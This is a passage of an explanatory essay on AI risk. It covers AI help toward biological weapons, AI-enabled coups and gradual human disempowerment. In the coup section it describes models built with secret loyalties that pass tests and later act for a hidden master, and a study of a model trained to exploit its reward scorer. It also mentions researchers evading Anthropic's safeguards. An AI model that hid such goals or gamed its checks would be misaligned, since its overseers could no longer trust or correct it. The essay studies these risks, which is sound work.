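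In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) object to relying on practical skill as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who did difficult chemistry to build a bomb. They also found that all three 2024 models they questioned gave accurate guidance on recreating a known virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

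That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can teach himself difficult work without AI, but that work was chemistry, and Aum succeeded at chemistry after failing at biology. Accurate guidance may not be enough either, because the Active Site participants who began with a workable plan still failed more often than not.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, makes a more careful objection. They say that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several different abilities. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher and in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the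 basic skills. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and medical science in 2022, so many people already have those skills.

The Active Site trial partly supports this. Hong and colleagues expected that keeping cells alive would be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group did it within eight weeks. But fewer than one in ten people in either group completed all three core tasks, so the skills are harder to combine than to learn separately.

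If Jia and colleagues are right, AI could matter most for the ability that takes longest to acquire. Aum's members could perform procedures, but they didn't recognise that their anthrax was harmless, which an experienced colleague might have told them. In the written test, o3 was better than most virologists at working out what had gone wrong, although a novice has to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. A small group therefore probably lacks the combination of expert judgement, practical skill and access to materials. AI has become good at expert judgement, gives limited help with practical skill, and doesn't supply dangerous materials.

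### From skill to expected deaths

Few of the people capable of starting a pandemic would want to, so an increase in their number doesn't translate directly into deaths. The research centre GovAI has built a model to estimate how many deaths such an increase would cause. GovAI assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of all people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would then rise from about 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, which GovAI equates to roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year. The figures imply that a successful attack would kill more than a million people on average, but that in most years nobody would die.

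The risk rises so steeply because few people can do the work now. If 2 percent of science graduates could make such a virus and AI raised that to 12 percent, six times as many graduates could do it. If the share of them who wanted to attack and their chances of completing the other steps stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would also rise sixfold. The same 10-point increase would make much less difference if half of all graduates could already make the virus.

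The Active Site trial did not find an increase of 10 percentage points, but it didn't quite rule one out. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, people with AI would succeed 2.62 times as often as people without it. In the internet group, 6.6 percent succeeded, so the rate with AI would be about 17 percent, almost 11 points higher. Even that result would not have shown the increase that GovAI's model assumes, because completing the trial's tasks was easier than making influenza from scratch.

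In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts directly about the risk. The typical expert put the chance of a human-caused outbreak with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those figures amount to chances of about 3 percent and 14 percent. Most experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by the time the institute published their answers.

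The experts also thought that protections on the companies' models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent, removing most of the added danger. But protections on a company's own service do little to reduce the risk from open models.

The institute then used the Active Site trial to test its forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result, including 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40 percent. This is a reason to be cautious about experts' estimates of the risk itself, which nobody can check.

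Learning the result changed opinions only slightly. The median estimated probability of an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates supposing a future trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 5 percent without it. The median rose to 0.7 percent in that scenario.

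A fivefold gain in novices' skill therefore only roughly doubled the estimated risk. That makes sense, because the estimate also covered accidental releases and attacks by trained virologists, which don't depend on what novices can do. Including accidents also makes the survey's estimate too high for the outcome tested here, a deliberate attack by a small group. GovAI's starting figure of 0.15 percent is lower partly because it covers only lone attackers.

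None of these figures is precise. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The estimates are most useful as evidence that informed people expect AI to raise the risk if it gives novices real laboratory ability, and that they disagree widely about the baseline risk.

### Five cases that Anthropic reported

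In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could help in developing biological weapons. The company had detected and stopped all five cases between December 2025 and August 2026.

Three of the cases in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) involved viruses. A group with links to a military research institute wanted help applying for a grant to make a virus spread more easily or cause more harm. A scientist spent weeks trying to adapt bird flu to spread better between people, and another sought funding to help a family of viruses evade the immune system. The other two involved toxins, which can't cause a pandemic.

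The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists do similar research to develop vaccines and medicines, and armies study diseases to protect their troops. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the work was connected to a state weapons programme. Some of the researchers used false accounts or disguised their location to get around Anthropic's restrictions. They may have been hiding a weapons programme, or may just have wanted the best available tool in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

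The report also does not show how much Claude helped. Anthropic did not compare these scientists with similar ones who had no AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers regularly evade its controls. When Claude refused to help the group with military links, the group sent the request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

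The cases also provide little evidence about small groups. The people involved were trained scientists, some with state funding, who could have pursued much of this research without AI. If a government used such help to develop a weapon, AI would be making an existing risk worse. The report is useful mainly as evidence that skilled people are already asking models for this kind of help, since most public trials have studied novices.

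### Known pathogens in more hands

For diseases that already exist, AI creates a newly accessible risk. The Soviet government could have released smallpox without AI, and a few specialists could probably have started a serious outbreak. Most people couldn't, and AI would help them more than it would help governments or specialists. It also amplifies the risk from specialists, who could use it to save time and make fewer mistakes.

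There is good evidence that AI gives novices and biologists better information and plans, but much weaker evidence that it helps novices finish the physical work. The largest trial found no significant effect on overall success. Newer models give better advice, but no study has yet shown that this improves results in a laboratory. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to carry out a biological attack that killed people.

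Someone with good advice would still face several barriers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, governments restrict access to the most dangerous organisms, and members of a group may refuse to take part or report the plan to the police. AI can also help people detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, which is part of the reasoning behind the laboratory described in the British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Detection and vaccines would reduce the deaths from an outbreak but might not prevent it.

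The verdict is therefore more certain than any estimate of the size of the risk. If an outbreak would kill a million people, raising its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. The Active Site trial was far too small, and too far removed from a real attack, to detect an increase of that size.

### Pathogens designed with AI

A pathogen designed with AI would be a new risk only if skilled people could not have reached the design by existing methods, even with many years and the money of a government weapons programme. An AI-suggested change to a known virus would not be enough, because Soviet scientists already used genetic engineering to try to make diseases harder to treat. It is hard to show that a design meets this test, because nobody knows everything a weapons programme could have achieved without AI.

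The closest evidence so far comes from viruses that infect bacteria. In August 2026, McPhillips reported in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* that scientists had used AI to create viruses with genomes unlike any known in nature. Igiogbe (2026) explains in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that researchers at the Arc Institute in California used a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model proposed complete genomes when given part of a genetic sequence. The researchers made the most promising genomes in the laboratory, and some produced working viruses.

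The experiment's template was a virus that has only 11 genes, can't infect people, and has been studied for ninety years. As a precaution, the model's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. The experiment shows that AI can write a working genome for a simple virus, but not that it can design a virus that makes people ill, let alone one that spreads among them.

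The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes that the viruses were truly new. Before generating them, the researchers further trained the model on viruses related to the template. eukaryote compares this to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a long poem with the same first line and plot. A model that returns a slightly altered *Rime* has learned that poem but hasn't shown that it can write a different one.

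This objection matters for the counterfactual test because a variation on a known virus may have a sequence that doesn't exist in nature and still be something biologists could have made by ordinary trial and error. In that case, the models would have amplified an existing ability by speeding up research. But the models could improve, and even eukaryote thinks researchers should stop this line of work before it produces something more original.

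Someone with a design for a virus would still have to make it in a laboratory and test whether it behaved as intended. An untested virus might not work or might spread poorly. A government or a well-equipped team of experts is therefore more likely to succeed first than a small group of novices. But once a team had made such a pathogen and shown that it worked, others might be able to copy it, as North Korea and Russia copied the leaked American hacking tool in 2017.

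In *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, Pappas writes that regulation has not kept up with this research. Bettelheim and Owens report that academic researchers warn that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers are particularly worried about training models on data that links a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Such data could help supply knowledge of what makes a virus dangerous to people, which the bacterial virus experiment didn't need.

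An AI-designed pandemic would be a new risk, but there is still little evidence that AI makes one possible. The possible harm is a stronger reason for concern than anything researchers have demonstrated, because a designed pathogen could spread or kill in ways that no existing vaccine or treatment could stop.

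## A seizure of power by a few people

If a few people took over a country and its citizens could never again choose or remove their rulers, that would be a catastrophe even if few people died. Plotters have overthrown governments for thousands of years, and elected leaders have dismantled the courts and parliaments that limited them. Nearly all of these people needed many others to obey them. The main reason to think AI creates a new danger is that it could do the work of those others.

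### Coups before AI

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, or between seven and eight a year, and 227 of them succeeded. Attempts have become rarer since peaking in the mid-1960s. More than two thirds were in Africa and the Americas. Europe had only 12, of which four succeeded, so the worldwide average is a poor guide to the risk in a long-established democracy.

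A newer count with a broader definition, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 281 were conspiracies that never became open attempts. The plotters succeeded in 472 of the other 880, or 54 percent. In both counts, plotters who acted succeeded about half the time, but people who expected to fail probably didn't try.

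Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few. Soldiers also stop coups. On 29 August 2026, hundreds of soldiers attacked an airbase in Niger's capital, and troops loyal to the country's military ruler retook it after hours of fighting, according to state media cited in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, had taken power in a coup three years earlier.

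Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally takes extra powers or refuses to leave. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* gives an estimate of 148 attempts from 1946 to the start of 2021, 110 of them in autocracies. The other 38 were in democracies, about one every two years worldwide. In Peru in 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support and stayed in power until 2000.

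Other elected leaders move more slowly and mostly within the law. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used it to pass a new constitution, change the election rules and fill the courts with its allies. Lists of coups don't include this because there was no single illegal act.

### Why plotters need other people

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they were taking over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Formally, the group commanded almost every armed person in the country.

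The plotters sent tanks into Moscow, but Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament to protect it. Some tank crews changed sides. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building, and on the third day the defence minister withdrew his troops. The plotters had the weapons and government posts they needed, but too few people were willing to kill for them.

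Something similar happened in a rich democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. Yoon denied giving the order. The soldiers didn't remove the lawmakers, and 190 of them voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave part of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

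Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 12 percent. If machines replace 15 commanders and always obey, the chance rises to 59 percent. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so a few early refusals can determine the outcome.

Watching a population also took a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, together one for every 59 people. Even so, it could follow only a small part of what people said. If everyone spoke 16,000 words a day, that would have been about 262 billion words daily. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so reading transcripts of everything people said would have taken 2.2 million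 readers, more than an eighth of the population.

AI could read the same transcripts for about $96 million a year, assuming a price of one dollar per million words. This estimate excludes the cost of recording and transcribing speech, and the software would make mistakes. But people now carry phones with microphones and hold many conversations in writing, so a modern government would need to collect much less by hand.

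But knowing what people say doesn't make soldiers obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and thousands of armed police and soldiers were ready, but they didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Three ways to do without them

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the best-known argument that AI could remove this obstacle. They argue that AI better than people at most tasks would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen, which a plotter could combine.

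A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The leader wouldn't have to start the process, because armies have their own reasons to automate. Machines react faster than people, and a country that keeps human crews may lose to one that doesn't. Somebody has to decide whose orders the machines follow. If they are built to obey any order from the president, the president can later tell them to surround the parliament, and there will be no soldiers who can refuse, as the Alpha unit did.

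A few people could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants if machines could do their work. Robots or drones would have to hold buildings and control crowds, not just destroy targets, and office systems would have to run ministries after their staff walked out. The machines would also have to carry out illegal orders reliably. Existing technology comes closest to this in office work, where AI already does much of the programming and analysis that skilled staff used to do, but no army has ground robots that could occupy a capital city.

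The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could instead build secret loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests, and governments and armies would adopt it in good faith. Later, on a signal or when it recognised an opportunity, it would act for the person it secretly served. Generals and ministers who would have refused to join a coup would have unknowingly supplied the means for one.

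The loyalty would have to survive further training by the customer, stay hidden from testers, and not become apparent too early. The company's own staff would also have to miss it or keep quiet. Davidson and colleagues expect this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer employees will understand how a model was developed. A model with such a loyalty could also pass it on to successors it helps build.

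In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could detect a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. An army that buys access to a company's model may be in a similar position to the fourth team. But the hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, which is much less elaborate than waiting for the right moment to help overthrow a government.

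A crude bias towards powerful people has already appeared in a public chatbot. In February 2025, users of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its hidden instructions included an order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed the line and blamed an employee. If its account is right, one person was able to bias a system that millions of people used. Users found this instruction quickly, but a loyalty built in through training would leave no such text to find.

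The third way would be for a few people in a company or government to have sole access to the strongest models, which they could use to plan strategy, design weapons, influence the public or break into military networks. They would need fewer human advisers, engineers and hackers, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. But their lead would have to be large enough to beat everyone else's defences, and they would have to turn the models' good advice into physical control.

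Outsiders might not know that such a lead existed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and may release less as competition grows. The paper warns that a company could therefore build up power undetected. It recommends that each company set rules for who may use its strongest models and why, create two internal bodies to supervise that use, and share information about the models with selected government agencies.

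All three ways depend on AI that does what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making AI obey its operators reduces the risk that it takes power for itself, but could give those operators more power than any person can be trusted with. They argue that many current methods of making AI follow human wishes probably make this kind of misuse easier, but that some methods could reduce one danger without increasing the other.

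An army can split during a coup because its soldiers have different consciences, but ten thousand copies of one AI model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way. The coup fails everywhere at once if the model refuses illegal orders, but if it obeys them, there may be nobody left to refuse. Whether the orders are carried out then depends on what a few developers did months or years earlier, rather than on what thousands of soldiers decide during the crisis.

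### Objections and replies

People still run the data centres, power stations, weapons factories and supply chains that AI depends on. An engineer who opposed a coup could cut the electricity to a data centre, and mechanics could leave drones without fuel or spare parts.

In Davidson and colleagues' argument, though, these people don't all have to support the plot. Unlike a soldier who storms a parliament, an electrician who keeps a data centre running may not know he is helping a coup, since his job may be the same as it was the day before. If the machines had secret loyalties, even the officers who deployed them wouldn't know. A coup can also succeed within hours, before a strike takes effect, and the new rulers could then threaten workers as ordinary dictators do.

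That reply is convincing for a coup in which machines have already replaced most of the army, but weak for one in the next year or two, because people still fly, load and repair most military drones and do nearly all the guarding of streets and buildings. Until that changes, a plotter will still need many accomplices, though AI can reduce the number.

Rival companies and foreign governments also have powerful AI and could help defend a government under attack. But Davidson and colleagues argue that one project could pull far ahead of the others if its AI speeds up its own research, because a lead of a few months could then be worth years of ordinary progress. Governments could also create such a lead by merging competing projects into one for national security.

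So far, though, rivals have usually caught up with the leading models within months. To seize power, a group would also have to turn its lead in AI into a lead in weapons or influence, which takes factories and time. But rivals protect a country only if they learn of a plot and can stop it, and a competitor's chatbot can't do much about armed drones that already surround the parliament. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keeping the best models available to many parties. This would make it harder for one group to gain such a lead, but it could also give terrorists and criminals more places to steal a dangerous model from.

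Courts, parliaments and armies can adapt as well, and much of Davidson and colleagues' paper is about how. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to look for secret loyalties in them. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. They worry that institutions will adapt too slowly, or that the people who want power will write the rules.

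Machines that obey the law could be a better barrier than soldiers, because nobody could frighten or bribe them. But plotters usually claim to be acting legally. The Soviet group said Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and Yoon used a power that South Korea's constitution gives to presidents. A system trained to follow the law would have to decide whether such a claim was true, perhaps within minutes and with information the plotters controlled. Requiring it to wait for a court ruling before acting would avoid this problem during a coup, but an army could hardly accept that delay during an invasion.

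### Who may direct AI for surveillance and force

Companies that supply AI can refuse to let a government use it in certain ways, so governments depend on their cooperation too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. It then reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first story. Microsoft's refusal made the surveillance less convenient, but probably didn't end it.

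A larger dispute began in the United States in early 2026. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either forbidden use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate.

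Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, and after criticism it added clearer wording against the surveillance of Americans.

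Both sides had a reasonable argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone, so "lawful" use now includes much more surveillance than it did when people had to do the work. On the other hand, voters elect a president but not the head of an AI company, and an executive who could switch off an army's software would have a kind of power that Davidson and colleagues also fear.

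The dispute shows that a company can act as a check on a government, but also that the government can punish the company and turn to a competitor. Such a check works best if all the leading suppliers have the same limits. The dispute isn't evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

Existing rules cover only part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A Pentagon directive requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance.

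Keeping a human in charge helps protect against a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a coup if that human is the plotter. The same is true of the agreement on human involvement in major military operations that, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. The 1991 plotters failed because many people had to agree. A rule to prevent coups would therefore have to require approval from several people who don't all answer to the same leader, at least for using armed machines inside the country.

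Anthropic has tried to build refusal into the model itself. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." But the document covers only the company's general-purpose models, and the company could rewrite it. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that a model follows its published rules.

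The rules for catastrophic risk mostly measure harms other than a seizure of power. California's SB 53 and OpenAI's framework both count casualties and financial damage, so a bloodless coup could stay below their thresholds. A company could therefore follow both without ever testing whether its models would help with a coup.

### Self-coups and coups without soldiers

A self-coup helped by AI is an amplified risk, because leaders in office have carried out self-coups without AI. AI could make a self-coup more likely to succeed by finding opponents, writing propaganda and replacing officials who resign. It could also make leaders more willing to try. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. AI probably helps most today with surveillance, because it can read more messages than any government could have hired people to read. A president who relies on human soldiers could still fail as Yoon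 did.

A coup with almost no human participants would be a new risk in a country with a large army, because it would require AI soldiers or secretly loyal military systems. The closest precedent is from 1978, when the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, an island state with a few hundred thousand inhabitants, and overthrew its president with about 50 men. A force that small could not have taken France, and even plotters who controlled the whole Soviet defence ministry could not succeed without willing troops.

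Whether the risk is new also depends on who the plotter is. Generals and presidents have always had some chance of seizing a large state, but the head of a technology company, with no troops, has had almost none. Secret loyalties in AI systems could make a coup newly accessible to such an executive, even if it still needed some human helpers.

The evidence for a coup without soldiers is much weaker than that for AI-assisted surveillance, because such a coup would require machines that armies don't yet have. But the danger could begin before full automation. If machines did half the work of a country's security forces, there might be too few people in the right places to stop a plot. Governments will also make many of the important decisions, such as whose orders the machines follow, when they buy the first systems. That will happen well before those systems could control a city.

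Someone who used AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' forum post argues that such a plotter would have to trust AI systems with the takeover and could hardly use people to control those systems. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotter would have removed the people best placed to stop them.

### Keeping power

Seizing a government and holding on to it are different problems. The thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who come to power in coups have shorter tenures than leaders who illegally extend their time in office. One likely reason is that a leader already in office has had years to choose loyal subordinates, while a new ruler depends on fellow plotters who now know how to overthrow a government.

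Dictatorships can end when allies betray the ruler, soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, the ruler dies without an accepted successor, or a foreign army invades. AI could make most of these less likely. Machines that replaced the ruler's allies would have no ambitions if they worked as intended, and machine police wouldn't hesitate in front of a crowd as the forces in Leipzig did. Surveillance could reveal a conspiracy when it had only three members.

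AI might even keep a ruler's goals in force after the ruler is gone. Human successors reinterpret what they inherit, as Mikhail Gorbachev did with Soviet communism. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of a ruler's or institution's goals and keep enforcing them for an extremely long time. A computer can store many copies of the same instructions and correct any that change.

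A dictatorship with a 2 percent chance of ending in any year has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 90 percent. Even that regime would probably end within 700 years. Permanent rule would require the yearly chance to fall towards zero and stay there, so the regime would have to deal with nearly every possible cause of collapse, including ones nobody had foreseen.

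There are reasons to doubt that any ruler could do this. Software needs updates and machines need repairs, so whoever controls the updates could threaten the ruler as an ambitious general would. If AI does that work too, the ruler has to trust systems that no person can check. Even perfectly stored instructions may suit the world badly after fifty years, and a system that can reinterpret them for new conditions may drift away from what the ruler wanted.

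Foreign countries are the largest obstacle to a permanent dictatorship. A regime that controls one country can prevent revolts at home, but it can't stop other countries from becoming richer or better armed. To be safe from them, it would need a lasting military advantage over every rival, agreements that its rivals never broke, or control of the whole world. Nuclear weapons might protect it from invasion, as they help protect North Korea, but not from every kind of outside pressure. A permanent dictatorship in one country is therefore less plausible than one with no powerful rivals left, and both are less likely if several countries have advanced AI.

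Long one-party or one-family rule is an old danger that AI could make worse. The Communist Party ruled in Moscow for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Rule that no revolt, betrayal or death could end would be new, because every earlier ruler needed human supporters and eventually died. Of the possibilities considered here, this one has the least evidence but would do the most harm, because the people living under it would have no chance to undo it.

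## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without a coup. If AI did most of the work, companies, governments and the media might slowly stop responding to what people want, even if nobody planned it and no AI system rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction.

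Handing over decisions isn't a catastrophe in itself. Airline passengers let a pilot decide almost everything, but they can choose another airline or vote for stricter safety laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the goals, the rules and who is in charge, from permanent disempowerment, in which they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People could be numerous and rich and still be disempowered. The outcome to test is therefore that humanity as a whole permanently loses the ability to change how it is governed or what its economy produces.

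### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have influence simply because institutions need them. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For example, a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. Employers need workers, and shops need customers with wages to spend.

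For more than a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and businesses would produce for whoever still had money. Companies that kept a person in charge of every decision would lose to faster rivals. Students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make people even easier to replace. In the milder version, people would live comfortably on investments or welfare payments while their share of the economy shrank. In the severe version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford food or housing.

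People could start to lose political influence once the state lives on taxes from AI companies' profits, because it would have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. Automated police and soldiers would make both coups and everyday repression easier. Citizens might still elect politicians, but AI would advise those politicians on which laws to pass, and would draft and interpret the laws. The laws could become too complicated for anyone to challenge without AI's help.

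Culture has depended on people in a different way, because a belief needs living followers. One that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI could keep producing and spreading a harmful idea even if its human followers fared badly. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

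Each of these institutions could correct the others, but Kulveit and colleagues think the corrections could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue. The AI companies would also have the money to lobby and advertise against the tax. People attached to AI companions might oppose limits on the companies that supplied them.

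### Drift before AI

Markets and bureaucracies often drift away from what people want, even without AI. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. In the early 2000s, some English hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside. Nobody had wanted this, but the government's four-hour target for emergency care counted only the time a patient spent inside the hospital, which gave staff an incentive to keep patients out.

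Such drift has had limits because institutions have depended on people. A hospital needs nurses, who can resign or talk to a newspaper, and a cigarette company needs its customers alive to keep buying. Even brutal governments have needed farmers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this dependence gave people some influence and eventually caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse, not that it made institutions just.

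### What oil money does to governments

The closest existing case of a government that doesn't need its people's work is a state that lives on oil, which political scientists call a rentier state. In theory, its rulers can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and people who pay little tax demand less say in government. Ross (2013) reviews the evidence in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds that oil wealth does seem to help autocracies survive. At the time of his review, no country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also describes a field experiment in one district of Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not.

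Other researchers dispute that oil is the cause, because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and controlled for fixed differences between countries. They found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed. Andersen and Ross replied that oil money only began to protect dictators in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and could keep most of the income. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models and allowed for a change after 1980, the link reappeared.

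Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* argues that the effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped democracy take hold in some other places. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's huge oil discovery hasn't transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

The evidence most relevant to today's democracies is the least settled. According to Ross, some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring down poorer ones. There are few oil-rich democracies to study. The research therefore moderately supports the idea that a ruler who doesn't need taxes is harder to remove, but gives little support to the idea that a rich democracy would fail because its revenue didn't come from its citizens' wages.

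AI could make a government much less dependent on its citizens than oil does, because oil states still need people to run ministries and staff the army. But a state often owns its oil, whereas AI profits go first to companies, which have their own interests and may resist the state. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the source of tax revenue matters much, because people's influence rests on what they can do when a government ignores them, such as strike, rebel or vote. If that is right, automating work and the security forces is more dangerous than a change in who pays taxes.

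### When people have no other work to move to

Earlier machines replaced people in one kind of work at a time. Weavers lost their trade to power looms, but other jobs remained, and employers as a whole still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could become better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear.

Horses went through both kinds of change. Railways took over long-distance transport in nineteenth-century America, but the number of horses kept growing, partly because horses still had to haul goods to and from the station. Engines later took over nearly all of their work, and the number of horses and mules fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

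For people to lose their influence, AI would have to replace physical work as well as office work. If AI did every office job but people still wired buildings, nursed patients and patrolled streets, those workers could have more bargaining power than they do now, because the rest of the economy would depend on the few kinds of work people still did.

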